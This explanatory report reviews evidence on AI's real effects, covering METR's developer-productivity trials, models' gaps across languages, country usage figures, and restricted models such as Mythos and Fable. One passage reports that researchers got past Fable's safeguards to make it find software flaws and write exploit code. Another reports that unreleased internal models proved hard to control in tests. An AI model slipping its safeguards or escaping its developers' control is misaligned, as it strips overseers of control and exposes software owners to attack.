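Tasks plausibly took between 2% and 39% longer with AI, so the trial is reasonable evidence that AI slowed these developers, but poor evidence of how much.

Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share instructing the AI, waiting for it and checking its work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code.

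### Why AI slowed these developers

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI and already knew their code very well, and the projects were large and complex. The AI was also unreliable and lacked the unwritten knowledge that long-standing contributors have. A newcomer to a project knows much less of its code, and someone starting a small program has no large codebase to deal with. The researchers said their results were consistent with large time savings for people in either situation.

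There is some evidence that the developers weren't slowed down by a lack of skill with the tools. Only 44% of them had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed down about as much as the others, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. However, 16 people are too few to settle the question.

The researchers also warned that better models might speed up even these developers. In early tests on the same projects, autonomous agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution but left out things like documentation and tests. The trial provides evidence about outcomes for experienced developers who used early-2025 tools on large projects they knew well.

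In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, one participant argued that newer models already needed much less guidance and that citing the result three months later would be a mistake. A year after METR published the result, Sina ran an article headlined *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (2026), which means "Writing code with AI lowers developers' efficiency by 19%". The article's summary correctly limits the finding to experienced open-source developers, but the headline applies it to AI and programmers in general.

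The headline's arithmetic is also slightly wrong. If each task takes 19% longer, a developer completes about 16% less work per hour (1 ÷ 1.19 ≈ 0.84).

### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many developers were starting to use agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results for ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks.

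| Developers | Estimated time per task with AI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Ten of the original 16, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later ranges include the possibility that AI made no difference. METR (2026) thought AI was probably helping developers more than it had in early 2025, based on conversations with participants. But it called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

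People have misread these results in both directions. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) corrects posts that had presented them as proof of an 18% productivity boost. *Vibe Coding* (2026), an academic review from August, describes the estimate for the original developers as "essentially unchanged", but it had moved by 37 percentage points, from 19% longer to 18% shorter. The reviewers may have missed a minus sign, because METR wrote the new figure as "a speedup of -18%".

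Others didn't hear about the follow-up. *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* recalls that the original finding was "all over the place", but its writer came across METR's February update only some time after it was published.

### How missing tasks distort the result

More developers refused to take part in the second trial, because they had come to depend on AI and would have had to do half of their work without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off.

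Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

To see how much this can matter, suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine are ordinary and take 4 hours each by hand, or 4.4 hours with AI because the developer has to correct its code. The tenth takes 20 hours by hand, or 2 hours with AI.

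| | By hand | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine ordinary tasks | 36 hours | 39.6 hours | 10% longer |
| One large task | 20 hours | 2 hours | 90% shorter |
| All ten tasks | 56 hours | 41.6 hours | 26% shorter |

AI saves this developer about a quarter of the time across all ten tasks. But if the developer doesn't submit the large task, for fear of having to do it without AI, researchers who measure the other nine perfectly will conclude that AI makes work 10% slower. Random assignment can't correct this, because it makes the tasks done with and without AI comparable only among those that developers submit.

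The same thing happens on a larger scale when a developer whose work is mostly such large tasks refuses to join. Unfinished work can also distort the comparison. Some developers in METR's trial were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people give up on the longest tasks, only the quicker ones are left to measure, and working without AI looks faster than it is.

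METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound on how much AI helped these developers. It added that the selection problem seemed to affect a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the distortion. A March 2026 reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tested how much selection could matter. The overall speed-up in METR's data was about 6%, and the estimate rose to 20% under assumptions about the missing tasks and developers that deliberately favoured large benefits. The reanalysis does not present the 20% figure as a best guess.

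Some of this was already happening in the first trial. The participant who warned against citing it later also held back tasks that felt too important or daunting to do without AI, and left out large, open-ended work. The 19% figure may therefore overstate the slowdown even for early 2025, although nobody has measured by how much.

### Who gains most

Before coding agents became common, researchers usually found that generative AI helped less experienced workers most. In a well-known study of customer-support workers by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, newer and less skilled workers gained much more than the best ones. An expert has less to learn from a tool's suggestions and may lose time checking them. METR's first trial fits this pattern, because AI slowed developers more on tasks they knew well.

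The second trial fits it less well. The new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones, where AI might be expected to help more. Yet their estimated time saving was 4%, compared with 18% for the original developers. The ranges around these estimates overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance, and the two groups may have held back different kinds of tasks from the trial. The results don't show that coding agents now help experts more, but the older finding about support staff may not apply to coding agents either.

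Gains for one programmer can also mean more work for another. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 companies up to March 2026 to compare firms that adopted AI tools at different times. After firms adopted coding agents, their programmers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more sets of changes for review. But the number of tasks and projects the firms completed did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%.

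Chen and Stratton attribute this to a bottleneck in code review, where a colleague checks new code before the firm uses it. Reviews took longer, involved more comments and more often led to revisions. So a programmer could be right that an agent saves hours of writing code, even if the company releases little more software than before.

### METR's most recent measurements

In the November 2026 pilot behind METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), everyone did the same task, so nobody could hold back the tasks that AI helps with most. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training program run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

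Nobody had to work without AI, which removes the main reason that developers had refused to take part. But this also means there was no comparison group without AI, so the pilot cannot show how much faster AI made either group. It also covers only one task, whose result is easy to measure. Still, it suggests that a change of model within the same year can make a large difference to a skilled user's speed, so an estimate based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a poor guide to the tools of late 2026.

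METR also spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly. The estimate also covers a whole company with unreleased models, so it doesn't show how much time AI would save a programmer elsewhere.

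The 19% slowdown no longer describes current tools. It remains a sound result about a particular group of developers in early 2025, and a useful warning that a tool with good benchmark scores may not save an expert any time. METR has not replaced it with a reliable figure for how much AI now speeds up experienced developers.

### How badly people judge their own speed

The finding that developers misjudged their own speed has held up better than the finding that AI slowed them down. On average, a task that would have taken them 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, but they thought it had taken 80. They were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer than others, but they misjudged the effect of AI. One likely reason is that developers don't do the same task both with and without AI, so they never see how long the alternative would have taken.

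This weakens enthusiastic reports from heavy users as much as it does the original developers' optimism. It applies to the Anthropic staff who said that AI cut the time their tasks took to a quarter or less, and to Karpathy's account of coding agents to the extent that it relies on how productive he felt. He could directly observe that an agent had finished a job that agents used to fail at, but it was much harder to tell how many hours it had saved him.

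METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. The gains in speed and value can differ because AI makes some low-value tasks quick enough to be worth doing. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of some data in an hour and count the days it would have taken by hand as time saved, even though they would never have built it without AI.

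If people in the survey misjudged their speed by as much as the 2025 developers did, the threefold speed-up would shrink to about 1.4 times. Working three times as fast saves 67% of the time, and subtracting 39 percentage points leaves a saving of 28%. So people can greatly overestimate a real benefit. Nobody knows whether the error is still that large with modern agents. METR knew of only one study that had compared beliefs with measured times for the same people, its own trial of 16 developers.

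Another approach uses records of what people did. METR (2026) took 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members' work with Claude Code and had a language model estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13. This method avoids relying on people's memories, but it depends on the model's estimates and still counts tasks that nobody would have done by hand. METR's *Notas de investigación*, a list of its research notes, describes the method as giving an upper bound.

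METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey, perhaps because they knew how wrong the 2025 developers had been. METR also examined the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see public results of two respondents' work and was confident that both had overstated the increase. Two others made claims that did not match what METR thought agents could do, and METR had too little information to judge another two. The seventh did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR suspected that the agents had increased the speed or quantity of the work more than its value.

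## Languages and countries: where the same model works less well

In the cases so far, people who reached different conclusions about AI had mostly used different products, or used them differently. But two people can use the same model, plan and settings and still get answers of different quality because one writes in English and the other in Yoruba, which tens of millions of people speak, mainly in Nigeria.

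### The same exam in different languages

Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives figures on how well its models answer the same exam questions in different languages. The current test is Global-MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects. Anthropic divides a model's score in each language by its score in English, so 90% means the model got nine-tenths as many questions right as in English. The table compares these results with the figures Anthropic was publishing for older models in October 2025.

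| Score as a share of the English score | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 80.1% | 72.9% | 64.7% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96.6% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 87.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.3% | 85.9% | 83.9% | 64.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.5% | 97.2% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 96.7% | 95.2% | 89.5% | 78.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.2% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
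| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 98.5% |

The gap has narrowed a great deal. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku got 37.6% of the questions right in Yoruba, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The best current model does almost as well in Yoruba as in English.

Haiku 5.5, the smallest of the current models, still loses 13%, and a loss of that size can more than double the number of errors. If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly in English and 87% as many in Yoruba, it gets about 78 right in Yoruba, so its errors rise from 10 to 22. Companies tend to give away their smaller models, so someone who can't pay and doesn't speak a major language may be disadvantaged by both the smaller model and their language.

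The improvement between generations is a little uncertain because Anthropic changed the test. The older results use professional translations of MMLU, the English exam on which the newer test, Global-MMLU, is based. The new scores also use the maximum reasoning effort, whereas the Claude 3.5 models had no reasoning mode. The new scores are therefore best-case results, and a person who types a quick question may see a larger gap. Anthropic also left out questions that its safety filters blocked or that a model did not answer. These made up at most 1.7% of the questions behind any score, but they could still matter because Fable 5.2's whole shortfall in Yoruba is only 1.5%.

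Other tests also find the largest gaps in smaller models. *DeepSEA* (2026) tested models on five kinds of task, professionally translated into 12 Southeast Asian languages. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash performed well in all of them, but smaller models did much worse in languages with little digital text, such as Burmese, Khmer and Lao. *HinTel-AlignBench* (2025) found an average gap of 8.3 points between English and Hindi. The gap was almost 26 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that anyone can download.

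An average over languages can hide all this. Across ten of the languages in Anthropic's table, including German, Japanese, Arabic and Yoruba, Haiku 5.5 averages 95.6% of its English score. Without Yoruba the average would be 96.6%, so a serious weakness in one language lowers the average by only one percentage point, and a test in English alone would not reveal it.

### How a bad test can exaggerate the gap

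*Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) examined MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems that professional translators had put into ten languages. GPT-5 solved 97.6% of the problems in English but 80.0% in French. The gap was odd because French is one of the languages with the most text for a model to learn from.

More than half of the gap came from the scoring software, which misread French numbers. In French, 2.000 can mean two thousand, but the software treated the dot as a decimal point. Once the researchers fixed this, GPT-5's French score rose by ten points. It rose by another 8.4 points when they corrected the questions, some of which the translators had accidentally changed. In one German problem, a discount on "every second glass" had become a discount on each additional glass, which gives a different answer. After the corrections, GPT-5 scored 98.4% in French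 and 99.6% in English, a difference of three questions.

The effect was even larger for Gemma 3 27B, a Google model that anyone can download. Its score in Bengali rose from 45.2% to 91.2%, mainly because the software had not recognised Bengali numerals. Anyone who relied on the first figure would have greatly underestimated how well the model does school maths in Bengali.

Even after the corrections, OpenAI's small GPT-OSS 20B solved only 81.2% of the problems in Swahili, compared with 99.6% in English. The corrected test may slightly understate the gaps between languages for the strongest models. The researchers mostly looked for mistakes in questions that strong models had failed, then retranslated or reworded those questions until a model could solve them. Some of those questions may have been hard because of the language, and the rewording could have made them easier.

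High scores on translated tests can make a model seem to know a language better than it does. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) found that models' scores on a translated maths competition closely followed their scores on a similar competition in English. The models also did most of their reasoning in English, whatever language the question was in. A model that gets better at maths will therefore score higher in Yoruba even if its Yoruba has not improved. The study had models translate texts from English into another language and back, then checked how much of the meaning survived. Unlike a multiple-choice exam, this tests whether a model can write in the language.

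Many of the translated questions also have little to do with the places where those languages are spoken. MMLU began as an American test and includes US history and law. A model that answers those questions equally well in Hindi and English may still know little about Indian tenancy law. Anthropic is working with two organisations to fill this gap for India with tests of local tasks in subjects such as farming and law.

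### Why models do worse in some languages

The most likely reason is that the models have learned from less text in those languages. According to *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), African languages make up very little of Wikipedia and of FineWeb-2, a collection of web pages for training models. They also had the lowest average scores for every model in a comparison based on texts in 200 languages. The report presents the link between scarce text and low scores as a hypothesis. Anthropic says that better training text in ten Indian languages improved its models, which provides some support, though other things about the models presumably changed at the same time.

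The amount of text available in a language cannot fully explain how well models understand it. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) describes a test of how well three popular models understood 12 languages. The models did better in several Romance languages, the family that includes Spanish and Italian, than in English, even though some of those languages have much less text available. In every language, the models understood less than people did.

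Some of what a model can do in English is also hard to get it to do in other languages. In the *DeepSEA* tests, models reasoned and summarised better when they worked through English than when they worked in the user's language. Users could ask a model to work through English, but few would think to. Even a fluent model can fail because of its tools, as when chatbots searched for the details of Hindi news stories and found English pages.

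### Why the same text can cost more

Developers who build services on a model usually pay by the token. Software called a tokeniser splits each text into tokens before the model reads it. A tokeniser built mainly around English may keep a common English word whole but break a Bengali word into several pieces. *Inherited Weights* (2026) measures the effect with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which has the same content in every language:

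premium = tokens in the language ÷ tokens in English

If the same text takes twice as many tokens in one language as in another, it costs twice as much to process at a fixed price per token. The model can also take in only half as much text at once, because that limit is set in tokens too.

The premium depends heavily on the tokeniser. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) found a premium of 1.56 for Bengali with OpenAI's GPT-4o, but about 4.5 with Qwen2.5 and Mistral, two families of downloadable models. An unfamiliar alphabet only partly explains high premiums. Yoruba uses the Latin alphabet, yet it had the highest premium with GPT-4o of any language in the study.

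Suppose a charity in Bangladesh runs a farming advice service that would use ten million tokens a month if it ran in English, at an invented price of $2 per million tokens.

| | Tokens a month | Monthly cost | Text that fits within the model's limit, compared with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10 million | $20.00 | 100% |
| Bengali, with GPT-4o's tokeniser | 15.6 million | $31.20 | 64% |
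| Bengali, with Qwen2.5's tokeniser | 45 million | $90.00 | 22% |

Models differ in price, so the charity should consider price as well as the premium. If a hosting company charged 40 cents per million tokens for Qwen2.5, the service would cost $18 a month, less than with GPT-4o's tokeniser at $2 per million.

Prices per token can mislead even in English. *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) found that the tokeniser for Anthropic's fifth-generation Claude models split a set of English texts into 84,000 tokens, compared with 52,000 to 54,000 for the other tokenisers. At the same price per token, processing those texts with Claude would cost nearly 60% more. The study recommends comparing prices per document. The median language in the study had a premium of 1.69 to 2.15, depending on the tokeniser.

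These costs fall mainly on developers, because people with a free plan or a subscription do not pay by the token. It is less clear whether needing more tokens also makes answers worse. *The Token Tax* (2025) compares English with 16 African languages and finds that languages split into more tokens tend to have lower scores. They also tend to have less training text, and the study cannot separate the two effects.

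### Which countries use AI most

Anthropic and Microsoft both publish figures on AI use by country, but they measure different things. Anthropic (2026) defines the Anthropic AI Usage Index as a country's share of all Claude use divided by its share of the world's working-age population, so a country whose two shares are equal has an index of 1. In September 2025, Anthropic put Singapore at 4.6 and Canada at 2.9, but Indonesia at 0.36, India at 0.27 and Nigeria at 0.2. Singapore therefore used Claude 23 times as much as Nigeria per working-age person.

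Richer countries generally use Claude more per person. Anthropic found that 1% higher output per person went with about 0.7% higher use per person. If that relationship holds across the whole range, a country with twice the output per person of another uses Claude about 60% more per person. Use had become slightly more concentrated by February 2026, when the 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use, up from 45% (Anthropic, 2026).

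Microsoft uses anonymised data from its own platforms to estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI. For the second quarter of 2026, the Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reports 73.3% in the United Arab Emirates, 64.3% in Singapore and 13.4% in Thailand. The United States ranked 21st with 33.0%, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), so being rich and home to the leading AI companies does not guarantee high use. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* puts the share below 10% in some of the poorest countries in Africa and Asia.

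Microsoft also compares the "Global North", broadly the richer countries, with the "Global South". The figures for late 2025 come from its *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026).

| | Late 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Global North | 24.7% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 14.1% | 16.2% |
| Difference | 10.6 points | 12.6 points |
| North divided by South | 1.75 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the divide as widening, which is true in percentage points. But use grew by about 17% in the North and 15% in the South, so the ratio between them barely changed.

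Language may explain some of the difference between countries. Microsoft found that people in places such as Malawi and Laos, where most speak languages with little digital text, used AI less than their income and internet access would predict. These countries may also differ in other ways, such as schooling or how many jobs involve a computer. The data are also weakest for the poorest places. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that Microsoft uses the regional average where it lacks data for a country, and that this affects many countries in Sub-Saharan Africa. Comparing countries that were given the same average cannot show what difference their languages make.

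### What a subscription costs and where people can buy one

A US$20 monthly subscription is much harder to afford in India than in Australia. Australia's output per person is A$101,438 a year, according to figures that Anthropic uses, or about A$8,450 a month, and the subscription is less than 0.4% of that monthly figure. In India, output per person was about US$2,700 in 2024, or US$225 a month, and the subscription is about 9% of that. Output per person includes company profits and other money that workers don't receive, so the subscription takes a larger share of most people's pay in both countries.

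Companies can charge less in poorer countries. OpenAI launched its Go plan in India in August 2025 for 399 rupees a month, less than $5. But by the autumn of 2026, Go subscribers had the same small chat model as people on the free plan.

People in some countries cannot buy the leading AI products. As of 2025, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offered its chatbot in China or Russia. Other countries may get products late. Anthropic opened Claude to the public in the US and Britain in July 2023 but did not launch it in the European Union until May 2024. For those ten months, a German who read praise of Claude had no ordinary way to check it. More recently, OpenAI at first offered Dots, its always-on agents, to Pro subscribers in only some countries. Companies limit where they offer products for many reasons, and government export controls are only one of them.

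Availability also affects the usage figures. People in China have capable products from Chinese companies, so their low use of Claude is not evidence that they avoid AI. Microsoft's estimates count more than one chatbot, but Our World in Data warns that they are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China.

### Growth outside the richest countries

Some lower-income countries are doing better than their rankings suggest. India had a low score on Anthropic's index, but it accounted for 5.8% of all Claude use in November 2025, more than any country except the US. Anthropic says India's user base is one of the fastest-growing in the world, though still concentrated in part of the population. IT-Online reported that the share of working-age people in South Africa who use AI rose from 21.1% in late 2025 to 23.1% in early 2026.

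Improvements in models' language skills may be helping AI use spread. Twelve of the 15 fastest-growing markets in early 2026 were in Asia, according to Digital Today, and Microsoft named models' improvement in Asian languages as one reason. It also credited investment in infrastructure, government strategies and consumers' enthusiasm, and its data cannot show how much each factor contributed. Some of this growth was in wealthier countries such as South Korea, which had the largest rise of any country in the second quarter.

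Models that anyone can download give people another way round high prices and missing products. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model of this kind, solved 95.2% of the corrected maths problems in Swahili and 96.4% in Bengali. A local company or university can adapt such a model and offer it in places that OpenAI does not serve. However, running a model of that size still requires powerful computers or a hosting company, and the smaller models that fit on a laptop tend to perform worst in these languages.

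### Why use is a poor measure of ability or benefit

Journalists can easily read too much into usage data. When Anthropic published its January 2026 figures, the *Financial Times* warned in a headline that rich countries' greater use of AI could deepen inequality. *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) objects that the data do not measure productivity, wages or growth. A country could use AI heavily for homework and recipes and gain little economically, while another gained more from a few good uses.

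Usage does not measure how well AI works in a country either. In a 2026 Anthropic survey, Claude users in poorer countries said AI could do a larger share of their work than users in high-income countries did, by about ten percentage points. If AI's weak skills in some languages were the main influence on people's opinions, we would expect the opposite. One possible reason for the difference is that workers in poorer countries do more tasks that AI can take over completely.

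Another is that Claude users in poorer countries are unusual. Where few people use AI, those who do are often technical workers with demanding tasks, and many probably write in English. Similar selection could explain why ChatGPT subscribers in Pakistan used so much reasoning. A Lagos programmer's satisfaction is good evidence of what AI can do for programmers there, but not of how well it would answer a market trader who asks in Yoruba.

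People can also benefit from AI without counting as users. Microsoft's figures cover selected AI websites and apps, but not AI inside other software. A patient at a Penda Health clinic in Nairobi may get a better diagnosis because GPT-4o checked the clinician's notes, but neither the visit nor the clinician's use of the tool would add to Kenya's total.

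## Mythos, Fable and unreleased models: capability that few can test

Some AI models are unavailable to almost everyone, regardless of their language or how much they would pay. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but offered it only to selected organisations, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Everyone else had to judge it from what Anthropic and those organisations published.

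### Who could use which model

About 50 organisations had access to Mythos at first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, all American, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was to be the first EU body with access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

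A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 only to trusted partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse and Mythos has fewer.

Fable had been available for three days when, on 12 June, the US government applied export controls, which limit foreigners' access to a technology, to both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. For those 19 days, Anthropic's customers had to use older models such as Claude Opus 4.8.

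The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable's safeguards. They had prompted it to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic answered that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5. It also argued that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, companies could hardly release any. Bove (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic's comparison is better evidence than most of what developers publish about restricted models, because anyone with the Amazon report can repeat it on commercially available models.

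Fable came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. According to Anthropic, it blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. An evaluator who tests Fable on security questions and overlooks those notices may be measuring Opus 4.8.

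OpenAI's restricted release began on 26 June, while Fable was still offline. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. Bloomberg reported that there were 20 partners, according to The Stack, and that the government approved customers one by one, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary.

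| Model | First users | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos | About 50 organisations, from April | Version 5.2 is open to organisations that pass Anthropic's checks |
| Fable | The public, from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July | Version 5.2 is open to the public |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 20 partners, from 26 June | ChatGPT subscribers had it by August and now have newer models |

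Access to Mythos has widened slowly. In September, Anthropic still limited version 5.1 to a set of US organisations, tbreak reported. On 6 October, the company merged Project Glasswing into a three-level programme, described in the Korean summary *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026). Higher levels block fewer requests and require stricter identity checks. Individual researchers can apply for the lowest level, which covers defensive work, but only organisations can get permission to simulate attacks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also invites applications from biomedical researchers. US public-sector security teams have been able to use Mythos 5.2 on a government cloud service since 30 November, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

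### The case for restriction and the complaints

Anthropic restricted Mythos mainly because a model that helps a company find and repair a flaw can also help an attacker find and exploit it. The restriction gave the owners of important software time to make repairs. By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months. It said it did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a general release, although it released Fable a week later. The programmer Simon Willison agreed with the original decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

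OpenAI was less alarmed about Sol. In its tests, Sol found bugs in Firefox and in Chromium, the software underlying Chrome, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. The company still wanted a gradual release because tests cannot cover every way of combining a model with other tools. Its next major model, Astra, did reach the "critical" level on OpenAI's cybersecurity risk scale. OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

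Organisations without access complained that giving some defenders a head start leaves others behind. In late April Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, called on the EU to demand access to Mythos. It argued that European banks could not otherwise test their systems against an attacker who had the model, The Next Web reported. Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow* reports that Anthropic then missed a European Parliament hearing on 6 May, citing short notice, which the Dutch member Kim van Sparrentak called "extremely worrying". OpenAI, by contrast, offered the European Commission access to its new cybersecurity model, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

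The Commission's AI Office is supposed to oversee such models, but TeckNexus' *Anthropic Mythos Model* says that Anthropic reportedly told the Commission to seek permission from the US government first. If so, the US government decided whether a European regulator could examine a model that might be used against European banks.

Other outsiders suspected a sales tactic. InfoQ (2026) describes a Reddit discussion about whether Mythos was hype, in which people recalled that OpenAI had once withheld GPT-2 on safety grounds. Anthropic had published a 244-page account of the model's abilities and risks, but a developer's own document can do little to reassure people who distrust the developer.

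### Stronger models inside the companies

Unlike restricted models, unreleased models have no outside users. More than two dozen sources told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models "far more powerful" than their public ones. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that these models have been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Many employees no longer believe their companies can release them safely. Some think researchers can solve the problem, while others want companies to stop training new models.

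OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. In the replies Axios reported, neither company disputed that the internal models were much stronger.

The sources were anonymous and gave no scores, so the size of the gap is unknown, as is whether it extends beyond technical subjects. But some of the models' work is public. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. By November 2026, therefore, the frontier including internal models was well ahead of the public frontier, at least in mathematics.

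### Why outsiders and developers talk past each other

A critic who wants to check a claim about a restricted model has to test a public one instead. If the public model fails, the developer can answer that the restricted model succeeds, and nobody outside the company can repeat the test.

This can happen even when the underlying model is the same. TechSpot reported Anthropic's own scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming through typed commands. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, and Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. A critic who ran the test on Fable and got 56% would have confirmed the first score but would still have to trust Anthropic for the second.

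An outside examiner with access to the restricted model can provide part of the missing evidence. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the British government institute has studied more than 30 leading AI systems. AISI ran Mythos Preview and the publicly available GPT-5.5 through a simulated network attack with 32 steps. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview completed about 22 steps on average with a budget of 100 million tokens, and that GPT-5.5 came close enough for the headline to describe it as matching Mythos. These results are good evidence that Mythos was more than marketing, but they also weaken the idea that it was far ahead of all other models, since the public could use one that did nearly as well.

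AISI's simulated networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack and no penalty for setting off alarms. The test therefore supports a best-case claim about attacks on poorly protected networks, but it doesn't show how either model would do against a well-run bank.

Examiners' results can also guide public advice. On 1 December Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to reassess their risks after two models solved AISI's hardest hacking test, which contained no planted flaw. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* summarises the advice as connecting fewer systems to the internet and fixing flaws within hours, which organisations could do without using either model.

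### The cryptography announcement

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

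Governments had already provided other evidence, so readers did not have to rely only on a statement from two companies that sell AI. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. The next day the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". According to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. In their statement, the companies then identified their findings as the ones in the NSA's announcement.

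Whitehouse's confirmation is strong evidence that a real weakness exists, because the NCSC has the expertise to judge one and does not sell AI models. It is weaker evidence about the models, because Whitehouse did not say how much of the work AI had done and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA. He spoke of one discovery, whereas the companies describe separate findings, so he may not have been confirming all of them. It is unclear whether British experts reproduced the result or relied on American work.

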